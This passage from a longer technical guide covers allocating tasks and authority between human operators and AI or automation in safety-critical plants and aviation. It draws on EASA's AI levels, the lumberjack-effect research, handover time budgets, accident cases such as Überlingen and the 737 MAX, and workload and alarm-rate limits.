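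Some practitioners have found even simple scales of little use. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group that reported several airlines had taught pilots a fixed ladder of automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations do not form a ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found levels of automation useful, and nobody did. Others still find levels helpful for discussing a design. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, recommends them for this purpose, and its subtitle calls levels and team design patterns "a shared language".

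### EASA's levels

EASA based its scale for AI in aviation on the four-stage model and added how much authority the person keeps as a criterion. The classification table in the 2024 concept paper does not include Level 0, but the description EASA gave to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 does.

| Level | What the AI does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision | Not stated | Sensor data processed in the background |
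| 1A | Supports the user in acquiring or analysing information | Full | A prediction added to a display |
| 1B | Supports the user's decision | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for an approach the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, and can redistribute tasks in real time | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
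| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can override it when alerted | Limited | One person overseeing a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Not applicable | None given |

Small design choices can change a system's level. If an operator accepts a recommendation and then closes a valve by hand, the system is at Level 1B. If pressing "accept" makes the system close the valve, it is at Level 2A, even though the operator has made the same decision. A person can intervene in every action at Level 2B but can override the system only when safety requires it at Level 3A.

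EASA classifies the system as a whole by its highest capability, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The classification stays the same even if the system does something simpler most of the time. It helps determine how much evidence an applicant must produce, but it doesn't show a designer which level is best.

Guidance for Level 3 is still in draft. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, EASA proposes two kinds of oversight. In the first, a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert. In the second, a separate oversight system replaces the human monitor. A plant that used the second kind would also have to allocate and check the oversight system's functions.

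### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers call the combination of stages and levels the "degree of automation." A system has a higher degree if it automates later stages, or automates the same stages more fully. The lumberjack effect is the idea that a higher degree helps in routine operation but makes failures worse. The name comes from the fact that a taller tree falls farther.

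Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (a perfect match).

| Result as the degree of automation rises | Average tau | Experiments |
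|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload as people rate it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat less workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer recovery from failures. The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In these, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the action themselves stay more aware of the situation. They also doubt that a medium degree of automation is best in general, because they found no level below which automation brought its benefits without these drawbacks.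 Most papers in the NRC review, by contrast, recommend moderate levels.

The figure of −0.90 is in effect the average of only two results, −0.82 and −1, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Students took part in most of the 18 experiments. Only one of the nine experiments that measured recovery from failure used professionals. It studied air traffic controllers and found no effect.

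Jamieson and Skraaning think that such findings do not carry over to complex workplaces. In the four experiments without student participants, a higher degree of automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios with four levels of automated procedures in a full-scope simulator, a complete replica of a control room. The level of automation had no effect on routine performance or workload, and situation awareness improved as automation increased, rather than falling as the lumberjack effect predicts. However, their table has no result for performance after a failure, the half of the effect that matters most for safety.

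In a later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the whole trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Their doubts had developed over many years. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) list studies of automation and teamwork going back to 1997, most of them in the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway.

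Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues counter in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, measures and results are too limited to support such a strong conclusion. Wickens, who helped to create the four-stage model, had already defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), where he argues that designers can get more use from the trade-off model if researchers simplify some parts and elaborate others.

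A project team has to decide before the two sides agree. The laboratory results give good reason to suspect trouble when the AI chooses the action, but they are too weak to predict how much trouble a trained crew will have. Keeping the choice with operators on dangerous faults loses some speed if the effect is small, but if the AI chooses and the effect is large, the team may not discover it until an accident. The team should therefore start with operators choosing the action on these faults, and test both versions with its own crews.

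The dispute also affects how to test. Dickerson and colleagues recommend simplified desktop simulators, on which many non-experts can try different allocations at low cost. These suit tasks that consist of following rules and practised routines. The team needs real operators to study wrong diagnoses of unusual faults, because diagnosing such faults takes knowledge of the plant that non-experts don't have.

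### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during operation. In one assembly method that Dickerson and colleagues describe, an algorithm first divides tasks between a worker and a robot by how demanding each task is. If the worker then slows down or makes too many mistakes, the algorithm gives the robot more tasks until the worker recovers. Other systems respond to physiological signals, the number of events, or thresholds that designers worked out beforehand. When the operator rather than the system makes the change, researchers call the automation adaptable.

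Changing the division of tasks during operation is attractive because operators need different help at different times. An overloaded operator can pass routine work to the AI, and an underloaded one can take some back, which keeps skills in use and attention on the process. *What to Automate* (2014) attributes many of automation's unwanted effects, including losses of efficiency and safety, to designers who fix its type and level in advance.

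But operators then have to know who is doing what at each moment, and an unexpected change can confuse them just when they are busiest. For this reason, most papers in the NRC review favor letting the operator control the change. An overloaded operator, though, must then find time to ask for help. As a compromise, the system can make the change at a preset threshold, so crews can learn when to expect it.

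Extra automation during an upset has another weakness. If the invented assistant began carrying out responses whenever more than ten alarms were active, it would start acting by itself when operators had the least time to check it. The alarms might also come from a failed group of sensors that was giving the assistant false information about the plant.

Regulators are not fully prepared for adaptive systems. Dickerson and colleagues cite an earlier NRC evaluation that found the agency's review guidance sufficient for monitoring and failure detection, but insufficient for the conditions that trigger a change and for operators' shifting roles. EASA's scale classifies an adaptive system at the highest level it can reach, even if it rarely operates there, so an applicant who adds an automatic mode for emergencies has to justify it as if it were always available.

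### Allocating the four stages in the invented plant

The plant treats the three dangerous faults in an average shift differently from the other 17. Its assistant still produces 20 recommendations, but operators don't see all of them at the same point.

| Stage | AI | Operators | New work for operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Collects readings and alarms continuously | Keep independent instruments in view | Noticing missing or false inputs |
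| Analyse | Names the likely fault and the readings for and against it | Confirm or reject the diagnosis | Checking at least one independent reading on dangerous faults |
| Decide, 17 ordinary faults | Recommends a response | Accept or reject it | Judging each recommendation |
| Decide, 3 dangerous faults | Shows its recommended response only after operators have chosen their own | Choose from the written procedure, then compare | Resolving disagreements |
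| Act | Nothing in the first version | Carry out the response | Confirming that it worked |

For the dangerous faults, the order of steps in the deciding stage leaves the choice of action to the operators and gives them a second opinion. It doesn't protect them from a wrong diagnosis. An operator who believes that the level sensor has drifted will look up the procedure for a drifting sensor, so the independent reading in the analysing stage matters at least as much. This version would be at Level 1B on EASA's scale, which does not bind a chemical plant.

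If the assistant acts only after operators approve each action, and they catch 80% of the roughly 620 wrong recommendations a year on the 17 ordinary faults, about 124 wrong responses reach the process. If it acts without approval, all 620 do. The team therefore allows automatic action only after approval (Level 2A), and only for responses that operators can easily reverse, such as switching to a spare pump. Operators still handle the three dangerous faults themselves.

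The team then tests this allocation with crews in the simulator. When the column floods, the crews have six minutes to cut the feed. If they take seven minutes to choose a response and compare it with the assistant's, the team has to reconsider whether automation is mandatory. A conventional trip that cuts the feed automatically may then be the better choice.

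## Dividing authority and designing the handover of control

After dividing the tasks, the team has to decide who may start, approve, veto or stop each action, and how control passes when the AI or the operator can't continue. A procedure may give operators a right to intervene that they never have time to use, so the team has to check that operators have enough time to use each right.

### Approval, veto and silence

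There are four common ways to share authority over an action.

| Arrangement | What the operator must know | How long the operator has | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | Enough about the plant to judge the advice, or to decide without it | Until the process reaches its limit, less the time the response takes | The operator follows wrong advice, or is too busy to read good advice |
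| The AI acts after approval | What the action will do and what would make it wrong | The same, although the AI may carry out the response faster | The operator approves out of habit, or a necessary action waits for someone who is busy |
| The AI acts unless the operator vetoes | The same as for approval, and that a countdown is running | The length of the countdown | A wrong action goes ahead because nobody was looking |
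| The AI acts and reports | What the AI did, what state the plant is in now and how to undo the action | No time beforehand; afterwards, until the effects are irreversible | The operator misses the report or reads it too late |

Approval and veto look similar on a screen, but if the operator does nothing, an action that needs approval waits, while one that is subject to veto goes ahead. The invented plant's assistant makes about 12,400 recommendations a year on ordinary faults. Suppose the operators are too busy to look at 1,240 of them, or one in ten. Under approval, about 1,180 right actions come late, and the 62 wrong ones do no harm because they wait too. Under a veto, the right actions happen on time, but the 62 wrong ones also go ahead. A veto therefore makes sense where delay does more harm than an occasional wrong action.

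The countdown also has to be long enough for operators to judge the action. If they need four minutes to diagnose a fault, a 30-second countdown lets them cancel an action they already distrust, but doesn't give them time to evaluate one they are unsure about.

Letting the AI act and then report suits actions that are easy to reverse, but the report has to cover the action's consequences as well as the action itself. If the AI switches to a spare pump, the plant no longer has a spare, and an operator who missed the report may still be counting on one when the next pump fails.

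### Responsibility without the means to act

A principle from research on automated vehicles can help the team find badly designed arrangements. It relates authority to ability, control and responsibility. Ability is having the skill and the means to do something, including the time and the information. Control is actually influencing what happens, and responsibility is being answerable for the result. For every part of a task, the principle requires:

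responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they had the authority to change, and they should be given authority only if they have the means to use it. Control requires both ability and authority, and whoever had more control should bear more responsibility.

Authority includes both the right to control something and the right to change who controls it. The Yokkaichi operators who telephoned a colleague before stopping the AI could have run the valves themselves, but they weren't sure they had the right to take control from the AI. The compressor operator in the invented plant had the same problem.

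The worst mismatch leaves the operator fully responsible for a system that does all the controlling. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, point out that even an operator who understands the situation perfectly may not have time to act. They doubt that it is wise to blame such an operator merely for having had full authority. Blame can also end an investigation too early, since investigators who have already blamed an operator have less reason to examine the design. Operators who expect to be blamed may protect themselves by taking over too often, or by approving everything because they can't check it anyway.

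Designers sometimes deliberately accept a mismatch between authority and ability. HAVEit, an EU project that built highly automated cars and trucks, let the vehicle brake by itself in an emergency when the driver would react too slowly. The driver could still override the braking because the law required it, even though the driver was then less able than the vehicle.

To apply the principle, the team can write down who is responsible for each action, then check whether that person has the information, the controls and the time. If any of these is missing, the team has to provide it or move the responsibility, for example to the managers who approved the AI's limits.

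### A time budget for taking over

Suppose a tank that supplies cooling water to one of the invented plant's reactors starts to leak. The tank runs dry 10 minutes after the leak first shows as a rising temperature. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice, 4 to diagnose the leak and 3 to act, which leaves 1 minute to spare.

If an automatic controller holds the temperature steady by opening the cooling valve further, the temperature looks normal for 5 minutes while the tank keeps emptying. Once the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to rise, the operator has 5 minutes left for work that takes 9. Even a skilled and attentive operator cannot take over in time. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control can camouflage a failure in this way until it is too late to correct.

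| Design | Minutes available | Minutes needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controller hiding the leak | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Controller hides the leak for 5 minutes | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| The same, but the AI names the leak at once and the operator accepts it | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| An alarm on the valve's position after 1 minute | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A tank 80% larger | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The alarm after 1 minute and a diagnosis in 1 minute instead of 4 | 9 | 6 | +3 |

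An earlier warning is usually the cheapest remedy, because the valve's unusual position shows the leak before the temperature does. But the alarm has to sound within a minute just to avoid a net loss. An alarm that sensitive will also respond to harmless disturbances, and operators may start to ignore it.

A slower process gives everyone more time without depending on software, but it helps less than it first appears because the controller can also hide the leak for longer. If the controller hides the leak for half the time the tank takes to empty, an 80% larger tank lasts 18 minutes and leaves the operator 9 minutes. Few existing plants have space for such a tank.

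The third remedy is a safe automatic default. A conventional trip could stop the reaction at minute 8 if nobody had dealt with the leak, even if the operator had left the room. Each trip interrupts production, and the process must have a state in which it is safe without further attention. A chemical reactor may have such a state, but an aircraft can't just stop in flight. The plant should install the trip for this leak. With the earlier alarm alone, operators would finish at minute 10, too late to prevent the shutdown. If the plant also cuts the diagnosis to 1 minute, they would finish at minute 7, just in time to prevent it.

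The budget so far uses average times. If takeover times are normally distributed with a mean of 9 minutes and a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of takeovers would last longer than 10 minutes and fail, even with no controller hiding the leak. The team should therefore budget for the slower crews it sees in the simulator and for an operator working alone at 3 a.m.

### Passing control in both directions

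In their joint paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC ask how the need for a person to intervene is identified, how control is handed over, and when and how it can return to the AI. They leave the answers to the developer.

Either the operator or the AI may notice that a person is needed. An AI can detect a missing signal, or readings unlike any in its training data. It is much less likely to report an error when it is confident, such as when it attributes a reading to sensor drift but the column is flooding. For those errors, the operator needs an independent reading and a rule for when to act on it. Operators should not have to prove the AI wrong before taking over. In the invented plant, the rule could be that they take over if the pressure difference across the column keeps rising for a minute while the AI reports a normal level.

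During a handover, the main danger is that each side acts as if the other is in control, so nobody is. If both try to take control, they may work against each other. Pilots avoid this confusion by using set phrases in which one announces taking control and the other confirms it. The HAVEit vehicles also required confirmation. When the automation asked the driver to take over, it kept driving until it detected that the driver had done so, for example by sensing hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal. If the driver didn't respond to escalating alarms, the vehicle brought itself to a safe stop.

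A plant can copy this if the AI asks for help while it can still control the process. The AI keeps control of the valves until the operator presses "take over" and confirms the current flow. If nobody does this in the time allowed, a conventional system cuts the feed. Pressing the button alone is weak evidence that the operator has taken control, since an operator may press it to silence the alarm, or may assume that control has passed when the system has rejected the request.

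Returning control to the AI is less urgent, so crews may do it carelessly. In HAVEit, the automation could normally only propose taking over more of the driving. A plant should likewise leave the return to the operator, who should first check that the process is steady, that the AI's readings agree with independent instruments, and that the cause of the handover has gone. If nobody knows the cause, the AI should stay off until an engineer has examined it. The AI must also start from the valves' current positions, not from where it left them, or the return will disturb the process. The nuclear regulators suggest that training may need to cover restoring the AI as well as taking control from it.

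### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, an automatic system that warns crews of approaching aircraft and coordinates their escape, commanded the passenger jet to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the passenger crew followed the controller, who repeated the order, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

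The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the passenger jet's crew had manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction. It also found underlying causes. The international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so crews could not be sure which order took priority. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had degraded the conflict warning and the telephone lines. TCAS did not send its instructions to the controller's screen.

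The controller was therefore responsible for keeping the aircraft apart but could not see the instructions TCAS had given the crews. The collision might have been prevented if both crews had followed the same source, whether TCAS or the controller. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This gives the machine's instruction priority over a human's, although the pilots still fly the manoeuvre.

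### The pilots Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

The pilots formally had final authority. They could counter the nose-down movement with switches on the control column, and could cut the electrical power to the motor that MCAS used. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that they would recognise the problem and respond correctly at once. In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so pilots in the tests did not face the other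 warnings that the failure set off. The crews of the two accident flights, and of an earlier flight that had the same fault but landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

On the first accident flight, the Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. Indonesia's investigators found that the manuals had given pilots no guidance on MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut the power to the trim motor, but according to the preliminary report from Ethiopia's investigators, the first officer then found that the manual trim was not working. The crew later restored the power, and MCAS activated again. The NTSB objected that the final Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, but Boeing had still relied on a response that it had not tested under the conditions in which pilots would need it.

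Boeing had estimated how long pilots would take to respond to a single clear symptom, but the crews faced several confusing ones at once. A plant makes the same mistake in its time budget if it measures the 4 minutes for diagnosis with one alarm on the screen, when a real leak would set off a dozen.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without the pilot's approval. In 2016 it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

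An approval button would not have helped that student. The system waits until almost the last moment, later than an alert pilot would normally begin to pull up, so it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying. A conscious pilot can override it. The number of saves comes from individual incidents, not a controlled comparison, but there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot in a dive would otherwise have crashed.

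### Should the human always have the last word?

Inagaki and Sheridan tested this claim mathematically with the example of a car whose driver fails to brake. If the computer only warns the driver, it prevents the accident when three things go right:

P(warning prevents it) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds)

If the computer brakes by itself, the last factor disappears:

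P(action prevents it) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking)

A warning works only if the driver responds, so automatic action prevents at least as many accidents, and more if drivers sometimes fail to respond. With assumed probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and, for the driver's response, 0.8, a warning prevents about 75% of accidents and automatic action about 94%. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines sometimes need to take authority from people automatically, even in human-centered systems.

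False alarms complicate this result. Both designs misjudge safe situations equally often, but an unnecessary warning annoys the driver, whereas unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. Whether automatic action is better therefore depends partly on how common safe situations are. Suppose a system meets 10 dangerous situations and 10,000 safe ones in a year, with nobody acting in any of them. Automatic action prevents about two more accidents than a warning does, but it also intervenes needlessly about 10 times if the system misjudges 0.1% of the safe situations, and about 500 times if it misjudges 5%.

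Those figures help explain why automatic recovery works in a fighter but would be a poor model for the invented assistant, which is wrong 5% of the time. The fighter's system does one narrow job and can wait until the danger is nearly certain. Inagaki and Sheridan note that waiting reduces false alarms but leaves a person less time to respond to a warning. Waiting is therefore more suitable when the machine acts itself than when it warns a person.

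People also care about what kind of authority the machine takes. In driving-simulator experiments from 2007 and 2008 that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might object more to a real system. A less forceful design stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver overcome the resistance. It prevents fewer accidents if drivers override it, but they can still change lanes when the computer is wrong.

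The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the only decision-makers. It warns against rules that give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings at AI's present stage of development. It has a reasonable case against opaque systems that nobody can examine after a failure. None of the three aviation systems above was a learned model, so the fighter's record can't show that an AI should have the same authority.

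Professionals may hold to their own judgement even when an AI system advises them. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students about a collision-avoidance assistant. Most said that its output hadn't changed what they intended to do. But the assistant never gave wrong advice in the survey, so their answers don't show whether they would have rejected wrong advice.

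People should not have final authority in every case. An unconscious pilot can't exercise it, and at Überlingen the crew followed a human instruction that contradicted the machine's better one. But the 737 MAX accidents show the danger of giving authority to a machine that acts on a single bad sensor. A plant should let a machine act without a human veto only if people have too little time to respond, the machine very rarely acts needlessly, and the action leaves the process in a safe state. In the invented plant, the conventional trip can meet these conditions, but the assistant doesn't, so operators should keep final authority over it.

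### When the operator is somewhere else

Operators may also have to take over from a distance. Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, define remote operation of a reactor as commanding and controlling it from outside the site boundary, not just watching its data from there. The distinction between monitoring and remote operation becomes unclear if staff at a monitoring centre recommend actions to the local crew, or if a supervisor at the centre tells the crew to raise power.

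A remote centre may be backed by a complete local control room, or the site may have no control room and perhaps only a limited panel for shutting down the plant. With a local control room, control may pass back and forth, so the two crews need a reliable way to verify who has it. Small differences between their displays, such as colours or equipment names, could give the crew taking over a wrong picture of the plant. Without a local control room there are fewer handovers, but there may be nobody on site to look at a pump or listen to it.

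Shipping offers a possible model for plants. In an industry review that Hughes Green and colleagues cite, remote piloting was typical in open water, which is slow and predictable, while skilled crews on board did most of the work near the shore. A plant could similarly hand over to local operators before a difficult phase such as a restart, rather than during it. It could also grant remote authority in steps, starting with monitoring only, then adding a short list of permitted commands, and then control of equipment that does not affect safety.

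Remote operation also takes up some of the time available to respond. If a remote operator needs one extra minute to open the right displays and understand the plant's condition, the 1-minute margin in the cooling example is gone. An operator who supervises two plants and deals with their leaks one after the other needs 18 minutes for the second. If the communication link fails, the operator can't take over, so each site needs a safe default that works without the link. When Hughes Green and colleagues wrote, NRC staff were still considering whether a plant's safety analysis may count on actions by remote operators.

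The NRC's Part 53 rules distinguish between reactors by whether they need operators to bring an event under control. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, a plant that does is "interaction-dependent", and one that does not is "self-reliant". This classification determines how much of the human factors work an applicant has to do. For an interaction-dependent plant with remote operators, the handover and the communication link become part of the safety case.

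NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include an April letter on remote operations and a May letter on autonomous operations. The April letter identifies the main human factors challenges and recommends what future guidance should cover. The May letter defines terms such as "autonomous operations" and assesses what further technical basis the NRC needs. The letters are preparation for guidance, so an applicant can use them to anticipate reviewers' questions but not as approval for a design. A planned letter on function allocation had no publication date as of late August.

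There is little experience with such reactors. *Researchers Achieve Remote, Autonomous Power Control Of Research Reactor In Real Time* (Dalton, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a system linking three US sites had adjusted the power of a small research reactor at Purdue University. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reported that the researchers also added a model trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The demonstration is a good example of keeping final authority in independent equipment, but it didn't test whether a remote operator can take over in an emergency. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from Sweden's radiation safety authority (SSM), notes that no reliable operating data yet support the assumption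 that small reactors need fewer operators.

### When there is no operator

EASA's draft guidance for Level 3 covers both remote and absent operators. If a remote person steps in only after an alert, the system must detect its own difficulty in time. If it makes an error with high confidence, it raises no alert and the person has no reason to look. A designer who relies on this arrangement should use a separate monitor with its own sensors to raise the alert, and start the time budget when the alert reaches the person.

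When nobody is involved in an operation, the AI has no one to hand control to. If designers use the independent oversight system that *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes, they have to decide in advance what the AI may do, when the oversight system stops it, and what safe state follows. If the oversight system uses the same sensors as the AI, it could repeat the AI's mistakes.

EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) raises the same question about air taxis that might choose a new route without a pilot on board. Responsibility should not exceed authority, so an absent operator can't be responsible for such a decision. The organisations that set the AI's limits and decided to put it into service are responsible,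 and they should accept this in writing before the first flight.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for systems at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. A chemical plant has no such timetable, and its managers could leave the assistant running alone on a quiet night simply by sending the second operator home or giving the remaining one another unit to watch. The plant would then have to work out the time budget again, even though the software was the same.

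## Keeping workload within limits

A crew has to be large enough to handle the worst half hour of the year. A manager who sends the second operator home on a quiet night is judging workload by its average instead. AI can lower the average enough to reassure managers while the peak stays too high.

### Too much work and too little

Overloaded operators cope by postponing tasks, checking fewer readings and settling for the first explanation that fits, so they catch a smaller share of problems even if they try as hard as ever. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) summarise earlier research on why this happens. People can hold only about four items in working memory without rehearsing them, and acute stress narrows attention and impairs judgement. An operator in this state may not notice a real alarm.

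Tasks also interfere with each other more when they need the same senses or the same kind of thinking, which is the main claim of Wickens's multiple resource theory. An operator can listen to a colleague while opening a valve, but can't read the assistant's explanation and a pressure trend at the same time. Written advice therefore adds to the operator's visual load when that load is already highest.

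Underload is harmful too. Bainbridge noted that attention fades when a task demands little, and in 2002 Young and Stanton proposed that attentional capacity itself also shrinks. If they are right, an operator who has been idle for hours starts an emergency with less capacity than usual. Research that Conklin and colleagues cite found that moderate stress helps performance and overwhelming stress harms it. Workload therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, although no single lower limit fits every job.

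### An average shift and an upset

The simplest way to calculate workload is to divide the time tasks take by the time available. In the invented plant, a fault takes 9 minutes to handle without the assistant and 5 minutes with it. During an upset, 10 faults occur in 30 minutes, and two operators have a total of 60 operator-minutes to handle them.

| Situation | Minutes of work | Minutes available | Share occupied |
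|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, 20 faults, one operator, no assistant | 180 | 720 | 25% |
| The same with the assistant | 100 | 720 | 14% |
| Upset, two operators, no assistant | 90 | 60 | 150% |
| The same with the assistant | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| The same with six false alerts from the assistant | 62 | 60 | 103% |

The assistant brings the workload of an upset within the crew's capacity, but each false alert takes 2 minutes, so five would use up all the spare time and a sixth would overload the crew again. False alerts are also most likely during an upset, because many readings are unusual at once.

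The crew is still better off with 62 minutes of work than with 90. But workload now rises by a larger factor between an average shift and the upset. Without the assistant, the share of the two operators' time that work requires rises twelvefold, from 12.5% to 150%. With the assistant and its false alerts, it rises about fifteenfold, from 7% to 103%.

The peak load rises if managers respond to the low average by removing an operator. The remaining operator has 30 minutes to do 50 minutes of work, a load of 167%. That is higher than the 150% that two operators faced before the plant bought the assistant, and it doesn't include false alerts.

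A load under 100% isn't always safe either. Suppose all 10 faults arrive at once and the crew takes them in order, 5 minutes each. The two operators finish the last pair at minute 25, within the half hour. But if the flooding column is third in the queue, they finish with it at minute 10, when the feed had to be cut within six minutes. The crew must know which fault to take first and have some slack. A common planning rule is to keep people occupied for no more than about 70% to 80% of the time. By that rule, even the 50 minutes of work is slightly too much for two operators.

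Wrong advice also uses up slack. If the assistant stays 95% accurate during the upset, there is a 40% chance that at least one of its 10 recommendations is wrong (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A crew that discovers the error after acting on it and then spends 9 minutes handling the fault unaided has 59 minutes of work, even without false alerts.

The plant can reduce overload during an upset by bringing in help early or raising the assistant's alert threshold. A shift supervisor who joins after 10 minutes adds 20 operator-minutes, which reduces the load from 103% to 78%. On quiet shifts, the plant can give operators more to do. If they handle 5 of the 20 faults without the assistant, their work rises from 100 minutes to 120 minutes (17% of one operator's shift).

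### Measuring the load on people

Calculating how long operators are busy leaves out effort. Nine minutes of routine valve changes and nine minutes of puzzling over contradictory readings count the same, and watching a screen may not count at all. Teams therefore also measure how hard the work is for the people doing it.

The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that operators fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The unweighted version on a scale of 0 to 100 is:

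workload = (mental + physical + time pressure + effort + frustration + (100 − performance)) ÷ 6

The formula subtracts performance from 100 because operators who feel they did well usually found the task less demanding.

NASA-TLX is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the work, but it reduces a whole scenario to one number, so a calm half hour can hide three minutes of very high workload. Operators also rate the situation they thought they were in. The operator who accepted the wrong diagnosis at three in the morning might have given that decision a low score because it felt easy. Since people use the scale differently, a comparison between two versions of a system is more reliable when the same people rate both.

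A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity during the work. For example, the operator might press a button whenever a small light comes on. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task is taking up more attention. But the extra task adds to the workload, and some operators will neglect it while others let the main task suffer. It should be used in a simulator because it would distract the crew of a running plant.

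Eye and heart measures are continuous and don't depend on anyone's opinion. Pupils widen with mental effort, and heart rate often rises with stress. But pupils also react to light, and heart rate also changes with movement and emotion, so neither reflects only workload. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory methods that estimate load from several body signals with more than 90% accuracy, but consider the sensors too invasive or fragile for a submarine's watch floor.

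Workload can also be estimated from the control system's own log, without the sensors. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used records of alarms, displays opened and control actions to study how operators behave during a process upset. They cite an earlier study at a Halden facility, in which software classified workload from system data and speech. It was right 61% of the time for crews and about 72% of the time for single operators. The most useful signals were the number of alarms and how much operators interacted with the system. That accuracy may be enough to help a team compare designs, but it's too low to decide from moment to moment whether an operator can take on more work.

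Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the operator's workload from the surroundings instead. On a submarine, more than 15 tracked vessels nearby would count as high workload, and the system would then hold back low-value security alerts. It would keep the hidden alerts for later audit and still send the operator some routine ones to review, because operators may otherwise start approving whatever reaches them. The proposal also treats workload separately from the danger of an attack, so that a busy crew still receives important alerts. It is untested, but a plant could use the same separation to delay minor messages when workload is high while still warning operators that a column is flooding.

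### Alarm-rate limits

Process plants have long used alarm counts as a rough guide to workload, and most of the limits come from two documents. One is *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association guide that engineers call EEMUA 191. The other is ANSI/ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). Its current edition dates from 2016. ISA said the committee was starting on a third revision in late 2022, but still refers to the 2016 edition in a list of publications that runs into 2026.

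The usual limits apply to each operator.

| | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable long-term average | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes | About 1 in 10 minutes |
| Highest manageable average | 1 in 5 minutes | About 2 in 10 minutes |
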